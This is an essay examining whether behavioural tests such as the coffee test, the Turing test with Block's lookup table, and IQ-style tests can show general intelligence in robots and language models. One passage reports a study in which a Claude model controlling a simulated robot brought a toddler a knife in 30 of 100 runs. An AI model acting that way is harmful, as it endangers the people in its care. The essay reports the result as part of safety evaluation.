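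On this account, people who considered chess the highest form of intelligence were ranking tasks by how hard they feel to humans. A chess program has complete rules and can see the whole board, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such rules and usually has to search the cupboards for what it needs. Conversation is more open-ended than chess, but a system can learn it from an enormous supply of text, while hardly anyone has written down physical details such as how firmly to hold an egg.

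For years, roboticists' experience fitted the paradox. In 2022 Google researchers built SayCan, in which a language model broke chores such as cleaning up a spill into sensible steps. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that producing the movements was the bigger obstacle. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson said of making tea that listing the steps is easy, but picking up the teapot and filling it is challenging.

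Still, the paradox shows only that chores are hard for machines, not that they require general intelligence. A cat crosses a cluttered worktop more gracefully than most robots, but it can't work out how to use a coffee machine. Difficulty lowers the pass rate of both general and narrow systems, so it doesn't alone make a pass better evidence of general intelligence.

### The robots that have made coffee

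In 2025 a team led by Ruaridh Mon-Williams built a robot arm with seven joints that makes coffee when someone asks it to aloud. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), the robot searches the kitchen for a mug, works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, and mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle in a set ratio. The robot also adjusts if someone knocks the mug aside.

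The drawers and the moved mug count in the robot's favour, because it coped with things its programmers had not specified. But it passed perhaps half of the test. It didn't have to enter a house or find the kitchen, and it made coffee from a jar, so it didn't have to work out a machine's controls. A wheeled robot called Memo, from the start-up Sunday Robotics, has done a harder handling task. TechSpot describes it making an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California, where it filled the filter holder with ground coffee and tamped it. That demonstration shows skill with an espresso machine, but not whether Memo could use a different one.

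### Eleven events out of fifteen

In September 2025, Holson published the Humanoid Olympic Games, a wider set of fifteen chores that he demonstrated himself. They included opening a door with a round knob, using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He chose tasks meant to require advances such as a sense of touch, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, a robot from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence had completed eleven with cameras but no force sensors, including spreading peanut butter and using a dog-poop bag.

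To teach the robot each task, someone steers it through the task by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of such data for most of its Olympic tasks. They put the robot's average success rate at around 52%, so a place on the list of eleven events means that the robot could do the task, though often not at the first attempt.

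Holson told Scientific American that with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, the robot might fail. Rivière and Denain noticed that in the demonstrations with keys, the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. It may have learned something closer to a set of movements that opens one lock, though a person watching the video would credit it with knowing how to use keys.

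Training a robot on the task can produce a false pass, in which the robot makes coffee without the general ability the test is meant to detect. The coffee test is especially vulnerable to this because everyone knows years in advance what the robot will have to make. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoid robots. Such training may well cost less than developing the general learning that the test's designers thought a robot would need.

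### Homes the robot has never seen

Transfer, the successful use of what a system has learned in new settings or on new tasks, distinguishes a broader skill from a rehearsed movement. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain found that robot makers rarely demonstrated transfer, and they advised readers not to assume it. The exceptions were laundry and tidying. One Physical Intelligence model folded fifty items new to it in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, was tested in other homes and tidied bedrooms nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes.

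Two problems remained open even there, and they make up most of the difficulty of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robots had not shown that they could adapt to new appliance interfaces or to objects in unexpected states, such as a dishwasher that is already nearly full. Robots had also barely used any kitchen appliances other than dishwashers.

A larger trial followed in September. The robot maker Figure AI rented thirty homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running its new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, called doing work in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the robot had to put away all thirteen to fifteen toys to succeed at tidying, partial work earned no credit, and any safety intervention by a human counted as a failure.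 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

Figure's comparison with a second model is more informative than the 56%. The second model had the same design and the same recordings of the three chores, but lacked Helix's prior training on Index, a huge collection of data on how people move and handle things. It succeeded 9% of the time. No test task made up more than 1.9% of Index, so most of the improvement probably came from broad experience, which supports the designers' decision to rely on broad learning.

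Even so, 腾讯科技 points out that only the homes and objects were new. Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places. The trial shows that the robot can do chores it has learned in new homes, which is real progress on the brittleness that Holson described, but it doesn't show whether the robot could learn a fourth.

### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models offer a different sort of evidence because they have wide abilities but little or no practice at the chore. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. This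 is closer to working out how to do a task than replaying hundreds of demonstrations is.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. Thirty of those came from three tasks it completed every time: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. On the other seven tasks it succeeded 31 times in 70. Across all the models, five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These results fit Moravec's paradox. One of the ten tasks was part of the coffee test, in which the robot had to pour at least 150 ml of water from a kettle through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5%. This tests handling but doesn't require the robot to search for the kettle.

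These models have improved quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate of OpenAI's Astra models on Ember-0, a set of sixteen tasks for a real two-armed robot, rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no system had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among all robot controllers, ahead of purpose-built systems. The work is still slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model finished one in ten, and each success took about thirty minutes and cost about $115.

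Playground's own analysis suggests that general intelligence may not explain all of the recent gain in robot control. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 362 points higher at robot control than its scores for coding and general intelligence would predict from earlier models. On Playground's scale, that difference multiplies the odds of beating a rival by about eight. The company believes that the AI laboratories have been training their models specifically for robots, though it concedes that public results can't settle the matter. If it is right, part of the gain again comes from practice, this time on many tasks instead of one.

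### Capable systems that fail

A person paralysed from the neck down could tell a visitor exactly how to make coffee in a strange kitchen, but would fail the test because the rules forbid physical help. Nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Psychologists would say that the person has the competence but cannot perform the task.

Robots fail for similar reasons. Physical Intelligence's machine lost one Robot Olympics event because its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, and *The Robot Olympics Are Here* (Harvey, 2025) remarks that better software would not have helped. How the model controls the body also matters. Anthropic found that its models handle objects far better when they work through a controller already trained to move a robot arm than when they control the arm directly. In the RoboColiseum trials, a model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it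 too awkwardly to lift it. When told to hold the handles, it picked the pot up with both hands.

A language model can take the test without a robot by directing a person. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger philh describes trying this in a London flat with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blogger sent Claude photographs and followed its instructions. Claude mistook a lab coat on a door for a washing machine, a Thermos mug for a French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee. It never asked to see the whole kitchen, so it never found the kettle and settled for boiling water in a saucepan. The session ended with a mug of coffee, though Claude had some generous help.

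Clumsy hands can't explain those mistakes. philh thought Claude kept relying on what it had already seen when it should have looked around. A model that directs someone else can therefore fail for reasons that do count against it, and this version of the test helps separate those reasons from irrelevant ones such as clumsy hands. Commenters who repeated the experiment had mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes in one flat, and GPT-5.5 needed six minutes in another. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both failed for a third commenter. In one of those attempts, the model repeatedly identified the wrong button as the power switch, then concluded that the espresso machine was broken.

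Each trial used a different kitchen, so these results can't rank the models. They do show that some language models can handle the searching and planning in at least some unfamiliar kitchens. It is harder to say how much credit the models deserve, because a human helper supplies many details without noticing, such as how to turn on a tap. Commenters suggested putting a person in Claude's place for comparison. One commenter, who gives technical support for factory equipment, doubted that a person would do much better. He had once told a customer to check that the cables were connected properly, and it took them twenty minutes to discover that one was missing.

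Some failures also come from the model rather than the body. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But a conversation would not have revealed that a model that knows toddlers shouldn't have knives might still hand one over. The coffee test can expose this kind of weakness, which is a good reason to keep it.

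### What would have to be unfamiliar

Defenders of the test can reply that a rehearsed robot hasn't passed it, because the kitchen has to be unfamiliar. Roboticists tend to agree that unfamiliarity is the hard part. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation a bigger challenge than dexterity, where generalisation means working out how to do even a simple task in a new setting or with new objects. Defenders can then accept everything critics say about training on demonstrations, but as an objection only to lax versions of the test.

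The test needs to specify what counts as "unfamiliar". If the robot has trained on the same popular capsule machine in a thousand other homes, using it in a new home tests little beyond the ability to find the kitchen. In a strict version, testers would choose the homes after the developers had stopped changing the system, and the developers would have to disclose which appliances it had trained on. The equipment would range from a stovetop pot to an espresso machine with labels in another language. The robot might also find an empty water tank, an unplugged machine, or only one mug, with yesterday's tea in it. Partway through, the occupant might move the cup or ask for weaker coffee. Testers would report the success rate over many homes, since one good cup could be luck.

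Two comparisons would help to interpret the score. One is to have ordinary people attempt the same kitchens, in case the organisers have made them so awkward that most ten-year-olds would fail too. The other is to have a person steer the same robot by remote control, seeing only through its cameras. If the operator can't get the lid off the coffee jar either, the problem is the gripper, but if the operator easily does what the robot couldn't do on its own, the problem is the software.

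A strict test of this kind would be very hard to pass by rehearsal, but the robot's makers would still know in advance that the chore was making coffee. Testers could check directly whether the robot's learning extends to similar chores, as the designers assumed it would. After the coffee, they could ask it to descale the machine, lay the table for a left-handed guest, or pack a suitcase, with no more preparation than a visitor would get. If a robot made good coffee in fifty unfamiliar houses but couldn't learn to lay a table, its success would be evidence only of skill at making coffee.

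## Could a machine without intelligence pass any test of behaviour?

Testers can expose a robot that has only rehearsed making coffee by asking it to lay the table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a machine that no such request would expose, because its programmers had stored a sensible response to everything a tester could say. He concluded that no behaviour is enough to make something intelligent. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, which is less than general intelligence. But a machine without thought would presumably lack general intelligence too, so his argument is relevant to the coffee and employment tests as well as Turing's.

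### The definition Block attacked

Block began by improving the definition he wanted to refute. Defining intelligence as passing the Turing test makes the test infallible. Defining it as a disposition to pass avoids this but still relies on judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one such as ELIZA. Block therefore dropped the judges and supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could say what makes a reply sensible without mentioning intelligence. He also replaced the disposition with a capacity, because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, can be intelligent without showing it. The resulting definition equates conversational intelligence with "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any remarks.

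This version survives the usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour. A good actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Block designed his machine to behave as if it were intelligent without being so.

### How the machine works

Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only a limited number of characters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists them all and keeps the ones in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

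When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up. A version that needs less storage uses a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

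*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes some of the conditions such a program would need to pass. The machine has to store a delay with every reply, because Aunt Bertha, whom it imitates, would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The test must have a fixed time limit, or no table would be long enough. The judges must not compare notes, since they might notice that all the conversations came from one table.

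Block thought the same method would work for a robot. If its eyes registered only a grid of black and white dots, they could receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a fixed time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each one. The robot would then make coffee in any kitchen and lay the table by looking up what to do.

### Why Block denies that it thinks

Block wrote that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it there. But Block allowed that engineers might one day build general methods of learning and problem-solving into a different machine, and that its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents.

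Block argued that our ordinary idea of intelligence already takes account of how someone produces behaviour. He was answering the objection that he had merely changed the meaning of the word, since people ordinarily judge intelligence by what someone does. In his example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both, but only by using each grandmaster's moves against the other. People who learn this stop calling Jones a genius, though his moves are as good as before.

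Block called this view psychologism. It allows for intelligent beings that don't think as humans do. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because psychologists found that their minds worked very differently from ours. He denied intelligence only to systems whose processing is as elementary as looking up a stored reply.

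*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports a consensus among philosophers that Block's machine would not be intelligent. McDermott disagrees. He argues that if scientists ever write a program that models a human mind, automatic optimisation could in principle turn it into a giant table, and that anyone who credits the original program with thoughts should credit the table with them too. His argument shows that the verdict is less obvious than Block assumed. But an optimisation that preserves a program's answers may remove the computation that made it intelligent. A printed table of logarithms, for example, contains the answers a mathematician would calculate, but it does no calculation.

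### The size of the table

Written English carries roughly five bits of information per word, which makes each word about as hard to predict as a choice among 32 equally likely ones. If a judge types 100 words over a whole conversation, the number of different things the judge might type is

32^100 = 2^500 ≈ 3 × 10^150

The machine needs a stored path for each hundred-word conversation. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so every atom would have to hold about 3 × 10^70 conversations. A hundred words is about half a minute of speech, and each further word multiplies the number of conversations by 32.

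Estimates for longer tests are even larger. Block cites 10^1500 conversations for an hour-long test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports McDermott's calculation that fifty exchanges would need a tree with about 10^22278 branching points. The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about what a judge may type, but no machine in this universe could store that many conversations or branching points.

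Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible. A definition is supposed to state what intelligence is, so one conceivable exception refutes it, even if nobody could build the machine. The same argument works against definitions still in use. In a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), a commenter used the table as a counterexample to the common description of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do.

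### Moor's reply: a pass is evidence

An impossible machine is a much weaker objection to using the test as evidence of intelligence than to using it as a definition. Five years before Block's paper, the philosopher James Moor (1976) argued in *An analysis of the turing test* that passing is good inductive evidence of thinking, meaning evidence that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. In later work, he explained that new evidence could overturn the conclusion, for example if investigators discovered that a hidden person had been operating the machine by remote control. Discovering that the machine used Block's table would also overturn it. Moor can accept that such a machine is conceivable and still treat passing as evidence, just as a doctor can trust a blood test while knowing that a contaminated sample would give the same reading.

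Turing seems to have taken a similar view. He said on BBC radio in 1952 that whether a machine could pass his test was not the same question as whether machines think, but was "near enough for our present purposes".

Douglas Stalker objected to Moor in 1978 that a computational procedure explains a machine's pass better than thought does. Moor answered that intelligence explains the pass at least as well. Both explanations could be true, since a machine might be intelligent because of the procedure it follows, depending on which procedure that is. Shieber doubted that Moor's approach would satisfy Block, because it is hard to judge whether "the machine is intelligent" is a better explanation than "the machine is looking up its replies" without assuming the answer. Shieber's own argument gives a reason to reject the lookup explanation.

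### Shieber's reply: no table would fit

The first of the two steps in Shieber's argument generalizes from the conversations a judge has tried to those the judge hasn't. If someone throws darts at random at a board and three-quarters of them land on red, then roughly three-quarters of the board is probably red, and more darts make the estimate more reliable. Likewise, a judge who picks lines of questioning at random can estimate what share of all possible conversations a machine could handle.

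Suppose a machine counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, and it passes the test if it replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of k trials. The chance that a machine without the capacity passes by luck is at most e^(−k/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and about 1 in 140 million for 300.

The second step concerns storage. A table that covers only half of all possible conversations is still half as big as the full table, and halving 10^150 entries makes no practical difference. Shieber calculated a very generous limit on how much information the universe could hold by assuming one bit in every region of the smallest size that physicists think could store one. The result was less than 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. A table exceeds that limit once the judge's questions contain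 about 670 bits, or 140 words. Less than a minute of unrestricted conversation would therefore expose any table that could physically exist. Even if the limit were too low by a factor of 10^1000, about 800 words would be enough.

Block had anticipated a related reply: defenders of the behavioural definition could add that the machine must not need exponentially growing resources, which would exclude the table. He answered that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what goes on inside the machine. Shieber agrees that the condition is about the machine's inner workings, but argues that a sufficiently long test can check it from outside.

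Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge chooses questions at random from everything that could be said, but real judges, such as those in Jones and Bergen's study, mostly make small talk. A program with good stored answers to the most common openings would do far better against them than against the judge Shieber assumes. He also warns that a transcript should not convince anyone but the judge, because other readers can't tell whether the judge chose questions freely or kept to subjects the program was known to handle, as happens in a rigged demonstration.

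Shieber also describes a six-line program that passes without any table. It takes part in two Turing tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other judge, as Jones did with the grandmasters' moves. Organisers can easily defeat it by cutting off outside communication, but it shows that a small program can pass without being intelligent.

### Levesque's reply: adding by the book

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) made a similar argument about addition, a much simpler task than conversation. He was responding to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives fluent written replies by following a rule book. Levesque instead imagines a person in a room who can't add. People outside pass in a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person must pass back the total using only a book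 for help.

Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on through twenty levels. To add twenty numbers, the reader uses the first to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues until the twentieth leads to the printed total. Someone who used Book A would get every sum right without adding anything. But the book would need 10^200 entries, so it can't exist. A partial copy with 10^20 entries, about the most anyone could store when Levesque was writing, would be useless, because the chance that it contains a randomly chosen list is 1 in 10^180.

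Book B is a pamphlet with a table of the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left, writing down one digit and carrying the rest. It handles every list that Book A would, and with trivial changes it handles longer ones. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

He then considers an intermediate case, Book C, which contains the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers and instructions for using those sums repeatedly to total a list of twenty. Following the instructions is still adding, with ten-digit blocks in place of single digits. But someone who only had to add two ten-digit numbers could look up the answer in the same table without adding. A system can therefore contain a huge table and still be calculating, and whether it has to calculate depends on how far the task goes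 beyond the sums in the table.

Levesque argues that if nobody can fake a twelve-digit answer to a single question, there is no reason to think an open-ended conversation in Chinese would be easier to fake. This is a convincing argument against tables of answers, but it is weaker against simpler tricks, because a sum is either right or wrong, whereas people forgive vague and evasive replies like ELIZA's. Book B also exposes a limit in the argument. A pocket calculator can total lists that nobody has ever written down, so it isn't relying on a table, but it can only do arithmetic. Ruling out a table therefore shows that a machine can generalise within the task, but not that it can do anything else.

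### What is left of Block's argument

Block's machine refutes the claim that intelligence is just the capacity for the right behaviour, unless, as McDermott suspects, its lookup table might think. But a test's value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely an intelligent system is to pass than an unintelligent one. Block's machine can't exist, so it doesn't raise the rate of false passes, which depends on what engineers can build.

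The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that excluding the table doesn't exclude every other way of simulating intelligence, and Block suggested one. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do might need just a fairly small number of stored trees and some tricks like ELIZA's. Block gave no design for it, and McDermott objects to resting the case on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That is a fair objection to the philosophical argument, since anyone can imagine tricks that work, but a tester still has to worry about tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

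Block also described a computer that would predict your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would need no table of conversations and could keep going for years. He thought it was arguably unintelligent because it would be calculating trajectories, not thinking about the question. This claim goes much further than his claim about the table. If an exact simulation of a thinker doesn't think, it is hard to say what behaviour or internal organisation could persuade us that a computer does. Block later told Shieber that his claim about the simulation went too far.

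### Does a language model resemble the table?

Now that language models trained on vast amounts of text have passed Turing's test, this is a practical question. Millière and Buckner take seriously the possibility that such models are Block's machine "come to life". Similar networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples that researchers have labelled at random, where there is no rule to learn. A language model might likewise answer an exam question by reproducing a solution from its training text. The presence of test items in the training data is called contamination.

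*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, and opposes, the sceptical view that a language model is more flexible than a fixed table but still depends on how often words occur together and on shallow rules of thumb. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) argues that we know exactly how people built these models and that prediction from learned associations is enough to produce their language, so only extraordinary evidence should persuade anyone that they also contain cognitive processes.

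Taken literally, though, the comparison with the table fails for the reason Shieber gave. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that Jones and Bergen tested, consists of 405 billion numbers set during training, which take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's reckoning, a table of that size could cover only about the first nine words the judge typed. Almost any conversation longer than a few sentences is new to the model, yet it still replies sensibly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a times table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give 13 × 12. A system that keeps answering correctly beyond its stored entries must be doing something other than looking up answers.

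The same paper also weakens the argument from how people built the models. Saying that a model predicts the next word describes its task but not the procedure it uses. In the same way, "give the total of these numbers" describes the task of both of Levesque's books. Engineers know how they trained a model, but the training could have produced something like Book A for one kind of question and something like Book B for another.

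Millière and Buckner propose treating memorisation as the default explanation for a language model's behaviour and asking whether the evidence rules it out. Psychologists who study animals similarly explain behaviour by reflex rather than reasoning until an experiment rules out the reflex. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can repeat long passages of their training text but can also combine patterns from it into new work. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds growing evidence that models generalise beyond their training data, and calls it premature to dismiss the possibility that they understand.

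How language models generalise is less settled. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which a model had to turn an invented adjective into a noun. The model produced "friquishness", and the best explanation was that the adjective resembled familiar ones such as "selfish", which take "-ness". The review concludes that models work mainly by comparing new cases with a very large memory of old ones. According to the review, people rely on analogy too, but they also form abstractions that the models seem to lack, which may be why a model needs so much more text than a child to learn a language.

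A system of that kind does much more than Block's machine, because nobody had stored "friquishness" in it. But analogy with stored cases works best when there are similar cases, and people have written down an enormous number of ordinary conversations. A model could therefore talk well about almost anything a judge is likely to raise and still do badly at a task unlike anything in its training data.

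## Why can a narrow test work for people and fail for machines?

A person's score on a vocabulary test partly predicts how well they would do at arithmetic, at puzzles with shapes and at many jobs. Whether a machine's score would predict as much depends on why the test works for people.

### What one test says about a person

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For example, people with strong verbal skills also tend to have good memories and to be good at imagining how shapes fit together. Psychologists measure this tendency as a correlation, which is 1 if either score predicts the other exactly and 0 if neither helps to predict the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation across a wide range of mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

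In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were correlated and proposed that a single variable, general intelligence, explained why, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The *general factor*, or g, is a statistical factor that accounts for much of this correlation and typically for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. Researchers still dispute whether any one capacity in the mind corresponds to g, but g helps predict how far people go in education and how well they do their jobs.

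A test can reflect g without looking much like a test of intelligence. In a matrix test, the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing and picks the shape that completes the pattern, which plainly takes some reasoning. A person's vocabulary is also partly the product of years of reasoning, even though a vocabulary question seems to take only memory. People who grow up in the same country meet roughly the same words, and those who are better at working out meanings from context end up knowing more of them. A vocabulary test would be a poor guide to the ability of someone who started learning the language last year.

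### The one-factor model

The simplest mathematical version of this idea is

x_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here x_i is a person's score on test i, and g is the person's level on the general factor. λ_i is the test's *loading*, which measures how strongly scores on that test correlate with g. e_i covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a skill that only this test needs. The scores and g are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.

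The model assumes that e_i has no correlation with g or with the corresponding term for any other test. Two tests then have nothing in common except g, and the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

corr(x_1, x_2) = λ_1 λ_2

If a matrix test has a loading of 0.8 and a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores that g accounts for, which is 64% for the matrix test and 49% for the vocabulary test. A set of tests with loadings of about 0.7 would therefore reproduce the typical human figures.

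A tester can also use the correlation to judge how much to conclude from one score. Suppose someone scores two standard deviations above average on the matrix test, equivalent to an IQ of 130. The best guess for their vocabulary score is 0.56 × 2 = 1.12 standard deviations above average, or about 117 on the IQ scale. If scores follow a bell curve, this person has a 91% chance of an above-average vocabulary. The guess is still rough, because vocabulary scores vary 83% as much among people with the same matrix score as they do among people in general.

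### Differences within a population

A loading describes how scores vary among the people who took the test, not what a mind needs to answer a question. Everyone who sits a written vocabulary test can read, so reading ability explains almost none of the differences between their scores, yet nobody could answer a question without it. If the group also included people who couldn't read, reading ability would explain a great deal of the differences, even though the questions were the same.

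A high loading can mislead in the opposite way. Vocabulary correlates with reasoning ability in people because of how people learn words. A dictionary file contains the answer to every question on a vocabulary test, but nobody would expect it to solve matrix puzzles.

A narrow test can be informative about people because they have similar brains and limited memories, learn from many years of ordinary life, and can't memorise a dictionary overnight. Engineers can give a machine a perfect memory, or train it on millions of examples of one puzzle and nothing else, so a machine can have one skill without the others that usually accompany it in people. For instance, most adults solve abstract visual puzzles easily but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have done the reverse.

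### An above-average score from 960 lines of code

In February 2011, IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The psychologist Douglas Detterman responded by challenging computer scientists to give their machines IQ tests instead. He offered to have experts on human intelligence write a new set of tests, but doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

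*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) points to a program that beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. An undergraduate wrote it as a project taking a quarter of a semester, and Sanghi and Dowe published the results in 2003. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. The program handled two main kinds of question. For a series such as 7, 10, 13, 16, it checked whether the numbers went up by a fixed amount, were multiplied by a fixed amount, or followed one of a few other standard rules. For questions that asked for a prefix or suffix to complete several words, it searched its list. On all other kinds of question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from random guessing.

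A person with the same score could almost certainly follow a recipe or learn a card game, but the program could only answer those questions. Anyone who interpreted its score as they would a person's would wrongly conclude that it had general intelligence.

Detterman could have answered with a harder and more varied set of tests, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agree that such a set would have defeated this program. But they object to choosing questions because current machines fail them. Websites do that with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors have to type to prove they aren't automated programs. A CAPTCHA separates people from current machines without measuring anyone's intelligence, and website owners have to replace it when machines improve.

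Their more basic objection is statistical. Psychologists calculate loadings from the scores of a population, and there was no agreed population of machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the notion of an average machine "ridiculous", since a programmer can make a machine behave in any way a computer can, including failing the easy questions and passing the hard ones. Using people's loadings doesn't help, because the little program could complete a series, which has a very high loading among people. Computers had so much trouble reading distorted letters that websites could use the task to keep them out, though its loading among people is presumably very low.

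Researchers have still applied human factor loadings to AI systems. *M3GIA* (2024) fitted a factor model to human volunteers' scores, then used it to calculate "general intelligence ability" for AI systems on a scale where the average person scores 100. The result looks like an IQ, but the model describes how people differ from one another, and AI systems may not differ in the same way.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would rather derive the difficulty of a question from mathematics than from anyone's scores. Hernández-Orallo had tried this in the 1990s with the C-test, a set of series to complete, each rated by the length of the shortest program that could generate it. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, so the ratings seemed to reflect something real. But the 960-line program scored slightly better than people on the C-test too, so a precise definition of difficulty evidently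 doesn't stop a narrow program from doing well.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists meet a milder form of this problem whenever they compare people from different countries or generations. Before comparing scores, they check for *measurement invariance*, the condition that a test measures the same thing in both groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) states it formally as

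F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where x is the score, w is the person's level of the trait, v is the group the person belongs to, and F is the distribution of scores. In other words, for two people with the same level of the trait, the group they belong to makes no difference to the scores to expect from them. An English vocabulary test breaks this condition if one group grew up speaking English and the other did not, because equally able people in the two groups will get different scores.

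The one-factor model makes the condition easier to check. To compare groups, researchers add an *intercept*, τ_i, the score to expect from someone whose g is zero:

x_i = τ_i + λ_i g + e_i

The strong form of invariance requires the loadings, intercepts and amount of noise in e_i to be the same in both groups, as *Position* (2025) explains in arguing for AI-specific tests. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. Researchers estimate these numbers separately for each group, and if the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the test is not invariant.

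A good score is weaker evidence of high g in a group where the test has a lower loading on g. Suppose a matrix test has a loading of 0.8 among people but only 0.1 among programs that engineers wrote to solve puzzles. A score two standard deviations above the average for people raises the best guess of a person's g by 1.6 standard deviations, while a score equally far above the programs' average raises the best guess of a program's g by only 0.2.

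Intercepts also matter, because a test can be harder for one group for reasons unrelated to the trait. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose slow and limited means of communication would have severely disadvantaged him on a conventional intelligence test.

The clearest evidence that a test can fail to measure the same thing in language models as in people comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models given a standard questionnaire about five broad traits tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers did not fall into the five groups that people's answers do. Yet the answers could still pass the usual check of internal consistency, so a researcher who ran only that check could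 miss the problem.

*Position* cautiously concludes that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have one at all. This evidence bears only indirectly on ability tests, where agreeing with everything earns no marks. But it shows that a machine can give the consistent answers a test's designers hope for while the test measures something other than what they intended.

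Nobody can check invariance on a single machine, because estimating a loading takes many test-takers. In 2012 that seemed to rule out the approach. Since then, companies and hobbyists have released thousands of language models, and people routinely give them the same tests.

### A general factor among language models

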